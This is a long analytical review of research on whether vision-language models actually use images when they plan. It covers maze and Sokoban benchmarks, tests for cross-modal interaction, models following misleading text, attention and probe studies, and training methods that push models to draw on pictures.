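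Grover and colleagues also had models convert each picture into a scene graph, a written list of objects with their properties and positions, and update it after every action. Replacing the models' own scene graphs with correct ones raised Intern-VLM 2's maze score from 43.2% to 59.0% and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 44.6% to 55.4%, so misreading the pictures was part of the problem. Scores remained below those from the text-only version, which the researchers take as a sign that simulating visual steps is inherently difficult. This is doubtful because a correct scene graph is also text, and the remaining difference could come from how the two texts describe the maze.

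### Does a high score show visual planning?

By spring 2026, some models could solve most mazes from pictures. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, gave models 100 mazes of up to 13 by 13 squares and asked them for an exact shortest route or a report that there was none. GPT-5.5 solved 96 of them in April 2026. GPT-5.4 had solved 91 in March, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had solved 79.

Claude models solved far more mazes from text than from pictures. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31 from pictures and 90 from a correct text grid. The score of 31 may overstate its ability, because 28 of the mazes have no route and a program that always answered "no route" should score 28. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 6 from pictures without extended reasoning, and 80 from text grids with a low reasoning setting. With that same low setting, it solved only 2 from pictures.

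Misreading the size of the maze was one reason. In three published examples, Claude Opus 4.6 read a 5-by-5 maze as 7 by 7, an 8-by-8 maze as 10 by 10, and a 9-by-9 maze as 11 by 11. It may have counted an extra row or column on each side, much as the models in the August study seem to have counted the blank margin.

Rodríguez Salgado argues that even the highest scores don't show visual planning, because the models copy the picture into a text grid and then search the grid in words. The proposed search is much like breadth-first search (the BFS of the title), which checks every square one step from the start, then every square two steps away, and so on. Claude's visible reasoning fits this description. It lists the maze row by row, tries a route, hits a wall and tries another. Sonnet wrote out a grid even when instructed not to.

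The evidence for GPT-5.5 is less direct. It solved 15 mazes without reasoning, 92 with a little reasoning and 96 with more. It solved only four of ten 20-by-20 mazes, and two of its answers hit the length limit. These results are consistent with a long search in words, but any step-by-step method would need more tokens for longer routes. Rodríguez Salgado claims that people, unlike the models, trace such mazes in seconds, but didn't time anyone.

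The paper also concludes that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 read the mazes correctly even without reasoning, because both solved all eight mazes that had few or no walls. When walls filled a quarter of the squares, GPT-5.4 solved only one of 15 mazes and GPT-5.5 solved two. But a nearly empty maze mainly tests whether a model can find the start and the goal, so some of the failures could come from misreading where the walls are.

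A model that copies a maze into text and searches the copy is using the picture, though people may not solve mazes this way. If someone moved a wall in the picture, a model that copied the maze correctly would change its route. A high score from pictures is therefore good evidence that the picture affects the plan, as long as the prompt doesn't also describe the maze.

### Results from November 2026

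The strongest models no longer do much worse on simple mazes when given pictures instead of text. In *Lost in the Grid* (2026), the proprietary models solved at least 82.2% of mazes in a single reply and at least 96.4% when they could act in several turns, whether the maze was given as a picture or as text.

A smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, still did much worse from pictures, solving 46.7% of the mazes over several turns, compared with 84.4% from text. Its main trouble was locating things. It gave correct positions 77.5% of the time from text but only 27.1% from pictures, and adding a ruler to the picture raised its accuracy to 77.9%. Coordinates brought a similar improvement in the *Witness* puzzles.

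The size of the gap also depends on how hard the planning is. *Lost in the Grid* includes Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get them permanently stuck. In Sokoban with a single reply, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scored only 7.6 points lower from pictures than from text, compared with 35.1 points lower in the mazes. InternVL3.5-8B solved at most 5.3% of the Sokoban levels in any format, so few that a problem with pictures could hardly show. In the easier mazes, when it received feedback on the board, it solved 65.8% from text and 8.9% from pictures. Similar scores from text and pictures can therefore mean either that a model reads pictures well or that it plans too badly for its reading to matter.

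Frontier models can still fail to solve mazes that contain unfamiliar objects. In *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026), two recent frontier models succeeded in 18 of 100 attempts, and neither solved a maze that contained a switch. The paper attributes the failures mainly to the models' trouble discovering what objects do. It leaves a text version of the same mazes to future work, so it is unclear how many failures began with the models misreading the picture.

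## Why does text often win, and do models combine the two inputs?

Most of the maze tests gave a model either the picture or the text. When a prompt contains both, the model can follow one, weigh one against the other, or combine them to reach an answer that neither gives alone. Visual gain doesn't distinguish these cases, because a model can gain a lot from a photograph without relating it to the text.

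### Adding and combining

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, devised a test for this. It works on any model that gives each possible answer a score. They run the model on every pairing of the texts and images in a test set, including pairings that don't occur in the data. For each original pair, they then calculate

additive score = text's mean score over all images + image's mean score over all texts − overall mean

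Hessel and Lee's method, empirical multimodally-additive projection (EMAP), replaces a model's scores with the closest ones (by squared error) that only add a contribution from the text to a contribution from the image. If the additive scores give equally accurate answers, the model's accuracy on that test doesn't depend on combining the inputs.

Suppose a model has to decide whether a pictured step must come before a written one, and it answers yes when its score is above 0.5.

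| | Photo: peeling onions | Photo: lifting fried onions out of the pan | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Serve the onions" | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| "Fry the onions" | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Mean** | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

For peeling and serving, the additive score is 2 + 2.5 − 1.5 = 3, which equals the model's score. The other three also match, so these scores are fully additive. All four answers are right, but they require only the information that peeling happens early in a recipe and serving happens late.

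The next table has different steps.

| | Photo: chopping onions | Photo: grating cheese | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fry the onions" | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| "Melt the cheese" | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Mean** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Here the additive score is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for every pair, so the additive version must give the same answer for every pair, and it is right half of the time. All the differences between the pairs come from interaction.

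Whether a step-order question requires a model to combine the image and text depends on what it asks. If the steps have a fixed sequence, the model can estimate how early each one comes and compare the estimates, which is additive and doesn't require combining the inputs. To tell a dependent step from an independent one, the model has to match details across the inputs, for example by identifying the onions in the photograph as the same onions mentioned in the sentence.

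How a benchmark presents the steps also affects whether a model has to combine the two inputs. MATEO gives both a description and a photograph of each step, so a model can compare the two descriptions, compare the two photographs and add the results. Gains from the photographs therefore don't have to involve cross-modal interaction, except where, for example, a photograph shows which of several described actions counts. ISO-BENCH shows one step only as a picture, so a model can't detect a dependency there without relating the picture to the text.

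### A better score without combination

Hessel and Lee first checked that the projection lowers accuracy on tasks that require combining the two inputs. On an artificial task in which the answer depends only on how the inputs relate, it lowered a neural network's accuracy from 99.0% to 53.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They also tested it on VQA v2, whose designers balanced the questions and photographs so that neither alone reveals the answer. There, the projection lowered the score of LXMERT, a vision-language network from 2019, from 70.3% to 40.5%, so LXMERT had evidently learned to combine a question with a photograph.

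By contrast, the projection made almost no difference on six of seven tasks built from social media posts, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet from its words and picture. In one sentiment task, a model capable of combining the inputs scored 80.9%, and a linear model that can only add their effects scored 76.1%. The better model's projection scored 80.7%, so almost all of its 4.8-point lead came from making better use of each input separately, though researchers would usually credit such a lead to combination.

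This weakens one piece of evidence from recipes. Pan and colleagues' network predicted dependencies better when its text and image vectors could interact (an F1 of 80.4) than when it only placed them side by side (76.1). The network may have combined the inputs, or the extra layers may have helped in some other way. Projecting the stronger network's scores would help settle this.

A zero loss under projection is a result for one model on one set of data, and the task might still reward combining the two inputs. Hessel and Lee show that addition is a severe restriction in general. If the text and the image each have one yes-or-no feature, there are 16 possible rules for a yes-or-no answer, and addition can reproduce 14 of them. The two exceptions are the pattern in the onion-and-cheese table and its reverse. With three features in each input, they sampled more than five million random rules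 and found none that addition could reproduce.

The method has practical limits too. It needs a run for every pairing of a text with an image, so 500 of each require 250,000 runs. It also needs a score for each of a fixed set of answers, and a freely written plan has no such scores to average.

### Misleading text beside a picture

A model that uses both inputs must still choose an answer when they conflict. Deng and colleagues, who coined "blind faith in text", tested ten models on 5,500 questions about photographs, documents, mathematical figures and screenshots of websites. They paired each question with three kinds of text: a description that supported the right answer, a similar one that supported a wrong answer, and an irrelevant passage. For most questions, GPT-4o wrote the right and wrong descriptions, and the irrelevant passages came from Wikipedia. The researchers warned the models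 in the prompt that the text might contain errors.

The table shows results for seven of the models on questions about everyday photographs. The last column gives the text preference ratio when the text is misleading. A higher ratio means the model gave its text-only answer more often.

| | % correct, no added text | % correct, misleading text | Text preference ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 | 68.2 | 9.6 |
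| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 70.8 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.8 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1 | 25.5 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5 | 50.8 | 29.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0 | 42.9 | 67.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5 | 28.7 | 85.5 |

The phrase "blind faith" fits LLaVA-NeXT-7B well but doesn't fit Claude Sonnet at all. The strongest proprietary models of the time mostly followed the image, while their cheaper versions and most open models often followed the text. Qwen2-VL-7B has a fairly low ratio but still lost 35 points. The ratio leaves out answers that match neither what the model says from the image alone nor what it says from the text alone, and the misleading text may have led this model to give many such answers.

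The effect also varied with the task. Misleading text lowered GPT-4o's score on mathematical figures from 58.9% to 41.2%. False brand names in website code did not lower GPT-4o's score, but they lowered the score of the open model Molmo-7B from 87.4% to 41.4%.

Three other results may help explain why models often follow the text. Larger models in the LLaVA-NeXT family followed misleading text less often, but still followed it most of the time. Another model, Phi-3.5, followed the text more when it came before the image than when it came after. The models also tended to follow whichever input had produced the more confident answer on its own. When confidence was low for both inputs, they often gave an answer that matched neither.

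Deng and colleagues suggest that text often dominates because these models learn from far more pure text than text with images. They derive upper bounds on a model's expected error, one for each kind of input, when it trains on N pure-text examples and M examples with images. Both bounds include a penalty for the mismatch between the two kinds of data, multiplied by M/(N + M) for pure text and by N/(N + M) for text with images. If 99% of the examples are pure text, the penalty is multiplied by 0.99 for inputs with images and by 0.01 for pure text.

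This plausibly contributes, but the argument is loose. The bounds limit how large the errors can be but don't predict their actual size. The derivation treats the training data as one mixture, whereas developers usually train the language model first and add images later. Also, a model that performs worse with images won't necessarily follow the text when the two conflict.

### How strong is each side's evidence?

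The misleading descriptions state an answer outright, while the model has to work out an answer from the picture. A model could therefore follow the text because it is clearer evidence, without any preference for text as such. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (October 2026), Barua, Mahowald and Rudman separated these explanations using an approach from psychology. Psychologists once thought that one sense dominates when the senses conflict, until experiments with degraded cues showed that people rely more on whichever cue is more reliable.

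The study has 2,765 questions, 2,000 of them from Deng and colleagues. Each comes with a passage that supports one answer and an image that supports another, and neither answer counts as correct. For four small open models, the researchers measured the log-odds

s = log [P(text's answer) / P(image's answer)]

A positive value favours the text's answer and a negative one the image's. They measured s with both inputs, with only the passage, with only the image, and with the question alone. The question-alone value is the prior, π₀, the model's leaning before it has any evidence. Subtracting the prior from the passage-only value gives the text evidence, e_T, and subtracting it from the image-only value gives the visual evidence, e_V. The formula for both inputs together is

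s = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π₀

The weights β_T and β_V are the only fitted numbers, with one pair for each model and dataset. A weight of 1 means that an input's evidence counts as much when the other input is present as it does alone. If a model favours text as such, β_T is larger than β_V.

Barua and colleagues varied the evidence by blurring the images and replacing words in the passages with random ones. They used six levels of each, for 36 conditions in total. They fitted the weights on the 11 conditions in which at most one input was degraded, then predicted the models' preferences on new questions in the other 25, where both were degraded. The formula accounted for most of the variation in preferences, with an R² of 0.86 for GLM-4.6V-Flash, 0.85 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 0.80 for Qwen3.5-4B and 0.69 for Gemma 3 4B.

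A rule that follows the more confident input did much worse, with an R² lower by 0.22 to 0.35. So did adding the evidence without fitted weights. When the researchers switched to other kinds of damage, blacking out pixels and making the passages vaguer, the original weights still predicted preferences almost as well as newly fitted ones.

With clean inputs, the text evidence was on average 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the visual evidence, for every model and dataset. But not all the models gave text more weight. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave text somewhat more weight than images, and Gemma 3 4B weighted them about equally or slightly favoured text. Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V gave text 0.56 to 0.68 times the weight of images, but still followed the text in many cases.

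The table shows how this happens in Qwen3.5-4B. The contributions and sums are calculated from the published averages for clean inputs.

| | Text evidence | Visual evidence | Weighted text | Weighted image | Prior | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 4.36 | −3.03 | 2.36 | −2.48 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Everyday photographs | 6.13 | −3.01 | 2.61 | −2.28 | −0.15 | 0.18 |
| Real-world scenes | 4.77 | −1.65 | 2.27 | −1.17 | −0.10 | 1.00 |

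On documents, the weighted inputs nearly cancel out. On real-world scenes, they sum to 1.00, which corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the text, even though the model still gives images more weight. The main difference from documents is that the model gets much less evidence from these images.

But visual evidence can be weak either because the picture is unclear or because the model misreads it. Barua and colleagues measure the strength of that evidence by how the model answers from the image alone, which doesn't distinguish between the two causes. The models favoured the intended answer at least 92% of the time when given only the passage, and 69% to 91% of the time when given only the image, depending on the model and dataset. Some of the text's advantage therefore probably comes from models misreading the images.

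The models in the main experiment have between 3 and about 10 billion parameters. Text carried less weight in larger versions of two of them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B weighted text and images almost equally, and Gemma 3 12B gave images slightly more weight. Qwen3.5-9B, however, weighted them much as the 4B version did. The researchers measured each model's preference by scoring two prepared answers instead of letting the model write its own. When the models reasoned freely and then chose between the answers, their choices agreed with the measured preference 75% to 82% of the time.

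### What the additive fit leaves open

Barua and colleagues also added an interaction term, β_I e_T e_V, which lets the strength of one kind of evidence change the effect of the other. It raised R² by at most 0.001. Since the rule of following only one input also failed, this is good evidence that the models use both inputs in these conflicts and do something close to adding them.

Models may still be able to combine the two inputs. In a conflict test, the passage and the image each offer a complete answer, so there is nothing to combine. The formula also misses some combination, because a model has to relate the question to the image to get any answer from it, and the formula counts that answer as visual evidence. LXMERT needed this kind of combination for 30 points of its score on VQA v2.

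In the example of the two bowls of onions, neither the prompt nor the photograph favours an answer on its own, so e_T and e_V are both zero. The interaction term multiplies them, so it is also zero, and the formula predicts a guess based on the prior. The formula would therefore be wrong about any model that reliably gave the right answer. The formula's success on conflicting inputs doesn't show whether the same models would solve the two-bowl problem.

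### Attention per token

Another explanation for why text wins, from Wu and colleagues, is that images take up so many tokens, many of them redundant, that the model's attention spreads thinly across them. They compared the inputs by dividing the average attention on a text token by the average on a token of another input.

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MMMU-Pro questions, their ratio was 2.3 in the first two layers and 33.1 in the last two. The image as a whole still received 54% of the attention in the last two layers, because the prompts had about 119 text tokens and 3,584 image tokens on average. Their other index divides text's share of the attention by its share of the tokens. It was 14.2 in the same layers, where text made up 3.2% of the tokens and received 45.6% of the attention.

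The ratio depends strongly on input length. When Wu and colleagues repeated the sound tokens given to an audio model, which adds no information, the ratio rose from 1.2 with one copy to 6.7 with five and 8.7 with ten. This supports the idea that long inputs dilute attention.

The weak point of this account is that it infers how much a model uses the image from how much it attends to it. Earlier layers can copy information from the image into the text tokens, and the last layers can then read it from there. Two experiments by Wu and colleagues show that a model's attention to an image can differ from its use of the image.

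One experiment removed 90% of the visual tokens from LLaVA-1.5-7B, either at random or by keeping the most informative ones. Accuracy went from 33.2% to 30.3% with random removal and to 33.7% with informed selection. The ratio in the last layers fell from 15.6 to 3.5 in both cases, although only random removal deprived the model of useful information.

In the other, they sorted questions into five groups by the same model's attention ratio and then removed the images. In the group with the highest ratios, where image tokens received the least attention relative to text, accuracy fell from 30% to 10%. In the group with the lowest ratios, it rose from 15% to 20%. The groups may have been small, since the reported accuracies are all multiples of 5%. The model must have been using the images in the first group to lose 20 points without them, however little attention each token received, although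 Wu and colleagues conclude that it neglects images most when it needs them most. For the same reason, the model in DriveMind may have been using its images even though image tokens received 1.8% of the attention while it wrote its trajectory.

### Seeing the soccer and writing "volleyball"

A model can also identify the right thing in an image and still answer from the text. Fang and colleagues tested for this in September 2026 using captions with a missing word, such as the one about women playing something on a beach. In that picture, the women play soccer and the men play volleyball. They used captions that the model had completed incorrectly from the text alone, and divided them by whether the model corrected its guess when given the picture. They then asked it simple questions about the picture.

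| % correct | Is soccer being played? | Are the women playing soccer? Are the men playing volleyball? | Are the women playing volleyball? Are the men playing soccer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, kept its wrong guess | 92.9 | 87.5 | 16.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B, corrected its guess | 98.7 | 94.4 | 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, kept its wrong guess | 64.1 | 74.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, corrected its guess | 78.2 | 89.4 | 57.6 |

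The last column has by far the largest differences. Fang and colleagues conclude that the models usually find the right object and relationship but fail to rule out the misleading alternative. They argue that more attention to the image therefore isn't enough, since the misleading volleyball is in the image too.

A simpler possible explanation is that the model tends to answer "yes". The correct answer is "yes" to every question in the first two columns and "no" to every question in the last, so a model with this tendency would produce the same pattern even if it recognized little in the images. Questions with the opposite answers, such as whether anyone is playing soccer when nobody is, would show how much the model actually recognizes.

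For the final decision, the researchers took the cases in which a model had answered all of these questions correctly. They then compared captions by the strength of the text prior, which they define as

prior strength = P(text-only guess) / [P(text-only guess) + P(correct word)]

The five models completed 93% to 98% of the captions correctly when the prior was below 0.99, and 90% to 96% when it was 0.99 or higher. Every model was less accurate with the strong prior, which fits the idea that a prior can override a correct perception, but four of the five differences are about one standard error or less. Models that passed all the questions nearly always wrote the right word, so most of the failures must have begun earlier, in perceiving the picture.

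Fang and colleagues also reworded captions to weaken the prior without changing what the captions describe. In one example, a mushroom a woman is "holding up to" a girl becomes one she is "holding in front of" her. Some of these changes altered the model's answer. The researchers selected such examples to show that the effect exists, so the examples can't be used to estimate how common it is.

Larger models showed less of the problem. Gemma 3 12B passed all the picture questions in 935 cases, and the 4B version in 193. The researchers suggest that simple conflicts may no longer reveal much bias in strong models, and that future tests should use evidence that is incomplete, ambiguous or spread across the picture.

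### Can ungrounded answers be read from internal activity?

The failure is obvious when a model describes an image that isn't there, as in the study by Asadi and colleagues. It is harder to detect when the image is present, because the same answer could come from the picture or from a guess. *Mirage Probes* (June 2026) tests whether the model's internal activity shows which of the two produced the answer.

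To label the answers, the researchers ran each question with and without its image. They labelled the answer given with the image as mirage-like if both runs gave the same answer in similar words, and as grounded if the model said without the image that it couldn't tell. They reworded each question four times and looked for pairs of wordings where one produced a mirage-like answer and the other a grounded one, so that each pair had the same image and nearly the same question. They then trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from the model's activity while the image was present.

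| Accuracy on matched pairs (%) | Radiology (VQA-RAD) | College subjects (MMMU-Pro) | Medical exams (MedXpertQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, probe | 75.0 | 65.0 | 68.0 |
| Ovis2.5-2B, words of the answer only | 61.9 | 57.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, probe | 72.0 | 57.8 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, words of the answer only | 59.1 | 54.8 | 45.5 |

Guessing would score 50%. The probes beat a classifier that saw only the words of the answer, clearly on radiology and by as little as one point elsewhere. The activity does seem to contain a signal, but it is too weak to flag individual answers reliably. Another kind of probe used the difference between the model's activity with and without the image and reached 97%, but this is less impressive because the label also depends on how the model responds without the image.

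The labels are the main difficulty. A model that reads an X-ray correctly but would have guessed the same diagnosis without it gets the label "mirage-like", even though it used the image, so the probes may partly detect questions with predictable answers.

*Mirage Probes* also proposes two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text and disregards the image. In the other, it builds a false image internally and answers from that. The proposal would explain why radiology questions, which offer few clues in the text, gave the clearest signal. But when the researchers trained probes separately on questions that people would need the image to answer and questions that they wouldn't, accuracy stayed around 60%. They present the two kinds as a hypothesis, and they didn't test whether altering the model's internal activity would change its answers.

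### Which parts hold for planning?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that answered questions or completed captions. Researchers have tested some of the same ideas on planning, most often by giving models text and images that conflict. In DriveMind, the models followed a false sideways velocity in the prompt. The images gave almost no evidence about speed, so the text would determine the output at almost any weighting of the two inputs. The result therefore doesn't show that the models follow text regardless of the image.

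The mirrored-path test is a better parallel, because the agent's written reasoning still supported the right direction while its trajectory went the other way. Cercola and colleagues found something similar in Alpamayo-1.5, which planned paths into obstacles that were detectable in its internal representation. Of the planning results, these two come closest to showing a model that perceives correctly but doesn't use that perception in its decision. The failure is clearer here than in the caption results, where models that saw correctly nearly always answered correctly.

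Priors matter in planning as well. Barua and colleagues varied the evidence but not the prior. Ahn and colleagues came close to varying only the prior when they rearranged the events in instructional videos, and GPT-4o often gave the familiar order anyway. Nobody has fitted the weights on the prior and the evidence to such data, so it isn't clear whether GPT-4o gave the familiar order because the prior was strong or because the video evidence was weak.

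There is almost no direct evidence on whether models combine the two inputs when they plan. Neither the additive projection nor the Bayesian formula appears to have been applied to a planning benchmark as of December 2026. Both need scores for a few fixed answers, so they can't be used on whole plans, but they can be used on questions about step order. A researcher could take the yes-or-no questions of ISO-BENCH, pair each of 100 frames with each of 100 sets of written steps, and compute the additive projection from the 10,000 runs. The frames and steps would have to come from the same recipe or closely related ones. Otherwise a model could show a large interaction just by detecting that a picture of frying cutlets doesn't belong with instructions for a cake.

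## What makes models draw more on the image?

Training a model on a planning task usually raises its score, but the score can rise without the model using the image more. In MATEO, fine-tuning doubled one model's score when it was given both text and photographs, but added only 5 points to its visual gain. In DriveMind, reinforcement learning improved the driving, but the agent still followed false speeds in its prompt.

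To show that a change made a model use the image more, researchers would have to compare its visual gain before and after the change, or check whether swapping the images now alters more of its plans. Hardly any planning studies do either. In some, however, the model can get the answer only from the image, so a higher score is good evidence that it is using the image more.

### Reasoning with imagined scenes

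It is hard to work out in words whether another bowl will fit into a crowded fridge. In *APIVOT*, Jin, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B to plan tasks like this in a simulated kitchen. While it reasons, the model can insert a "visual thought", a sequence of 16 vectors, rather than a viewable picture, that represents the scene after the next step. They trained the model to bring these vectors closer to an image encoder's output for the scene that actually followed.

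Training had three stages. The model first received the correct later scenes, then learned to produce its own visual thought at every step, and finally learned to produce one only where space was tight. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three kinds of task with 100 test examples each.

| Training | Reasoning during the test | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Text | 18.8 |
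| Text reasoning | Text | 24.4 |
| Text and visual thoughts | Text | 28.2 |
| Text and visual thoughts | Visual thoughts when the model chooses | 41.9 |
| Text and visual thoughts | Visual thoughts at every step | 45.9 |
| Text and visual thoughts | Correct later scenes supplied | 48.2 |

"Text" here describes the reasoning, not the input. In every row, the model receives a picture of the kitchen and a list of objects and their positions, so the 17.5-point gap between the text-trained model and the one that chooses does not come from access to the picture.

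Jin and colleagues suggest that mixed training helps even when the model reasons only in text, but the difference (28.2% against 24.4%) is about one standard error. The 17.5-point difference is far too large to be chance. If the text-trained model didn't also go through three stages of training, some of that difference could come from the amount of training. The extra vectors also give the model more computation before it answers, whatever they contain. Filling them with a scene from another kitchen would show how much their content matters.

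Some indirect evidence suggests that the model uses the picture. The object list gives the centre of each object but not its size, so the model needs the picture to judge what will fit. The model's lead over other planners grew from 7 points to 17 as the target spaces became more crowded. But Jin and colleagues didn't remove or swap the picture of the kitchen, so we don't know how much it contributed.

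Letting the model choose when to imagine a scene saved computation by shortening its reasoning by 39%, but it lowered its success rate by 4 points. How often the model chose to do so also depended heavily on its training data. When 75% of the steps in the final training stage included a visual thought, the model later produced one on 56% of steps. With 50% in training, it produced one on 20% of steps. With 25%, it did so on only 3%, and its success rate fell to 25.4%. A model trained on many examples of text-only reasoning seems to drift back to it.

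### A teacher that reads the board as text

*Learning Visual Spatial Planning from Symbolic State via Modality-Gap-Aware Self-Distillation* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses text to teach a model to plan from pictures. The tasks are crossing a frozen lake without stepping into a hole, finding the way through a maze, and carrying a printer to a table. During the test, the model sees only a picture of the board and a question that doesn't describe the board.

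Their method, MGSD, begins with 18,000 examples of questions about what is on the board, such as where the holes are. In the next stage, the model (the student) writes out its reasoning from a picture. A frozen copy of the original model (the teacher) reads the same reasoning, but it has an exact description of the board and the correct plan in place of the picture. At each token, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing

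loss = Σₜ Σᵥ pₛ(v) log [pₛ(v) / p_T(v)]

where *t* runs over the positions in the student's text, *v* over the possible next tokens, and pₛ and p_T are the student's and the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the student has written that there is a hole in column, and gives "3" a probability of 0.7 and "2" a probability of 0.3. The teacher knows that the hole is in column 2 and gives those tokens 0.01 and 0.99. The loss at this position is about 2.6, and it would be zero if the two agreed. The student thus gets a correction at the very word where it misread the picture, whereas a reward for the finished plan wouldn't reveal where the mistake was.

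The table gives the average success rate for Qwen3-VL-4B over the three tasks.

| Version of Qwen3-VL-4B | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 11.2 |
| Trained to copy correct plans | 18.2 |
| Questions about the board only | 17.7 |
| Teacher only | 16.8 |
| Both stages (MGSD) | 30.5 |
| Both stages, but the teacher sees the picture instead of the description | 11.2 |
| Original, given the description instead of the picture | 36.9 |

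The 8-billion-parameter version improved from 17.2% to 35.6%. Luo and colleagues call the last row an upper bound, but it comes from a model without their training, and MGSD exceeded it on the 5-by-5 lakes (60% against 51%).

This is better evidence of image use than the kitchen result because the prompt doesn't give the layout of these boards, and a model can seldom guess a whole route. A separate test also suggests that training didn't simply make the model a better planner. With correct descriptions, the original model solved 35.2% of the tasks and the trained model solved 37.9%, a much smaller improvement than with pictures.

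The same test shows why questions about the board weren't enough. They raised the model's F1 score for recovering the board from 29.2 to 43.1 out of 100, but its success rate with correct descriptions fell to 24.3%. The model read pictures better but planned worse, so its overall score rose only a little.

Luo and colleagues also removed or moved objects in one picture, kept the model's text fixed, and measured how the probability of each word changed. MGSD's words depended on the picture in roughly the right places. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning gave a valid plan for the same picture, but its reasoning contradicted the rules of the task. One example can't establish a general difference, though the same measurement would work on a whole test set.

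### Planning without words

In *Visual Planning*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) removed language by using a model trained only on images and video. The model plans by generating a picture of the board after each move, and a program compares successive pictures to identify each move. The model neither reads nor writes text, so it isn't a vision-language model in the sense used here, but the tasks are almost the same as in MGSD.

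The model first learned from random walks to produce legal moves. Reinforcement learning then gave it 1 point for a move towards the goal, 0 for a legal move that made no progress, and −5 for an illegal one. It found a shortest route in 80.6% of the tests, compared with 53.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B fine-tuned to write correct routes in words.

Most of this 27-point lead came from reinforcement learning. When Xu and colleagues trained the image model only to copy correct routes, as they had trained Qwen, it scored 56.1%, 2.5 points more than Qwen. Reinforcement learning didn't help the text planner on the frozen lake, where the two versions of it they tried scored 54.4% and 60.1%, compared with 68.6% when the planner was trained to copy correct routes.

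Xu and colleagues attribute the text planner's difficulties to the information it loses when it puts the picture into words, and they have some direct evidence. When they trained Qwen to list the coordinates of everything on the lake before giving its route, 25.7% of the lists were wrong, and it solved 74.4% of the boards. If every wrong list led to a wrong route, misreading would explain nearly all the failures. But comparing the two planners can't isolate the effect of planning in pictures, because they are different models and the image model was first trained on random walks and then rewarded after each move rather than for a whole route.

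The image model uses the image, because it has no other input. It is less clear whether it learned a general way of planning. It solved 82.4% of 6-by-6 lakes, the largest size it was trained on, but only 20.4% of 7-by-7 lakes.

### Leaving the planning to a program

Researchers can also make the plan depend on the image by using the model only to identify which facts hold in it. A classical planner then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from those facts to the goal. The planner has no information about recipes or household habits, so it can't base the plan on what people usually do.

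Merler and colleagues compared this arrangement with direct planning in ViPlan. In their version, a program turns each possible fact into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent is holding a bowl, and the model answers from the current picture. The model also checks the preconditions before each action and the effects afterwards, and the program makes a new plan if something doesn't match. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over five open models and four versions of each method.

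| | Blocksworld | Household |
|---|---|---|
| The model plans directly | 9 | 34 |
| The model answers questions and a program plans | 46 | 5 |

In Blocksworld, the agent rearranges columns of coloured blocks that are all visible. The questions are easy, and there is no usual way to stack a red block and a blue one. On the hardest tasks, the models succeeded 1% of the time when they planned directly, while the program succeeded 24% of the time.

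The household tasks need many more questions, and the robot's view often doesn't show enough to answer them. Small error rates add up, as they do when a model reads a maze tile by tile, and one wrong answer can stop the program. In one case, a model mistook an open window for a closed one, so the program ordered the robot to open it, which was impossible. The opposite error can make the program reject an action that the robot needs.

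The household result therefore shows that relying on the image doesn't guarantee success. The program's plans depended heavily on what the model reported from the pictures, and this made them worse. Merler and colleagues suggest that the direct planners did better because they drew on language priors. That's plausible, but the direct planners also received a written description of objects that were out of view, and without a condition that removes the pictures, we can't tell how much the pictures contributed.

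In one published failure, a direct planner relied on that account. The task was to put two bowls in the sink, and both were listed in the text as being in a cabinet. The robot carried the first bowl to the sink and, while still there, tried to pick up the second, although the cabinet was no longer in view. The model's reasoning was that the bowl was in the cabinet and the cabinet was open, so the robot could take it. After the attempt failed, the robot tried again.

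### Is reading the picture the weak point?

In *Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?*, He, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had the model do more of the translation. It had to write a whole problem file in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for planning programs. The file lists the objects, the initial facts and the goal. The researchers supplied the actions, with their preconditions and effects. They used simulated blocks, photographs of real blocks from four angles, and household scenes with several pictures each.

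The paper first appeared in September 2025, and a later revision tests GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-235B. Both models did much better on all three sets when they wrote the file and left the planning to a program. This may not contradict ViPlan's household result, because the pictures in this study together showed every relevant object, and the model described the scene once instead of checking it before and after each action. The models may also have been at a disadvantage when they planned directly, because the researchers limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, which leaves little room to reason through a long plan.

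The goal in each file comes from the text and the starting facts come from the pictures, which helps to locate the errors. Every file had valid syntax. Qwen made clearly more mistakes in the starting facts than in the goals, which suggests that vision is its main limit. GPT-5.2 did about as well on the starting facts as on the goals, or better. He et al. conclude that vision holds back weaker models, while stronger ones have largely overcome the problem but still struggle with the more complex scenes.

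However, not every mistake in the starting facts is a failure to see. The models left out true facts more often than they invented false ones. For example, a block standing alone needs two entries, one for being on the table and one for having nothing on top of it, and models often wrote only one. A model that does this may have seen the block correctly but not written down everything it saw. If so, these mistakes make vision look like more of a limit than it is.

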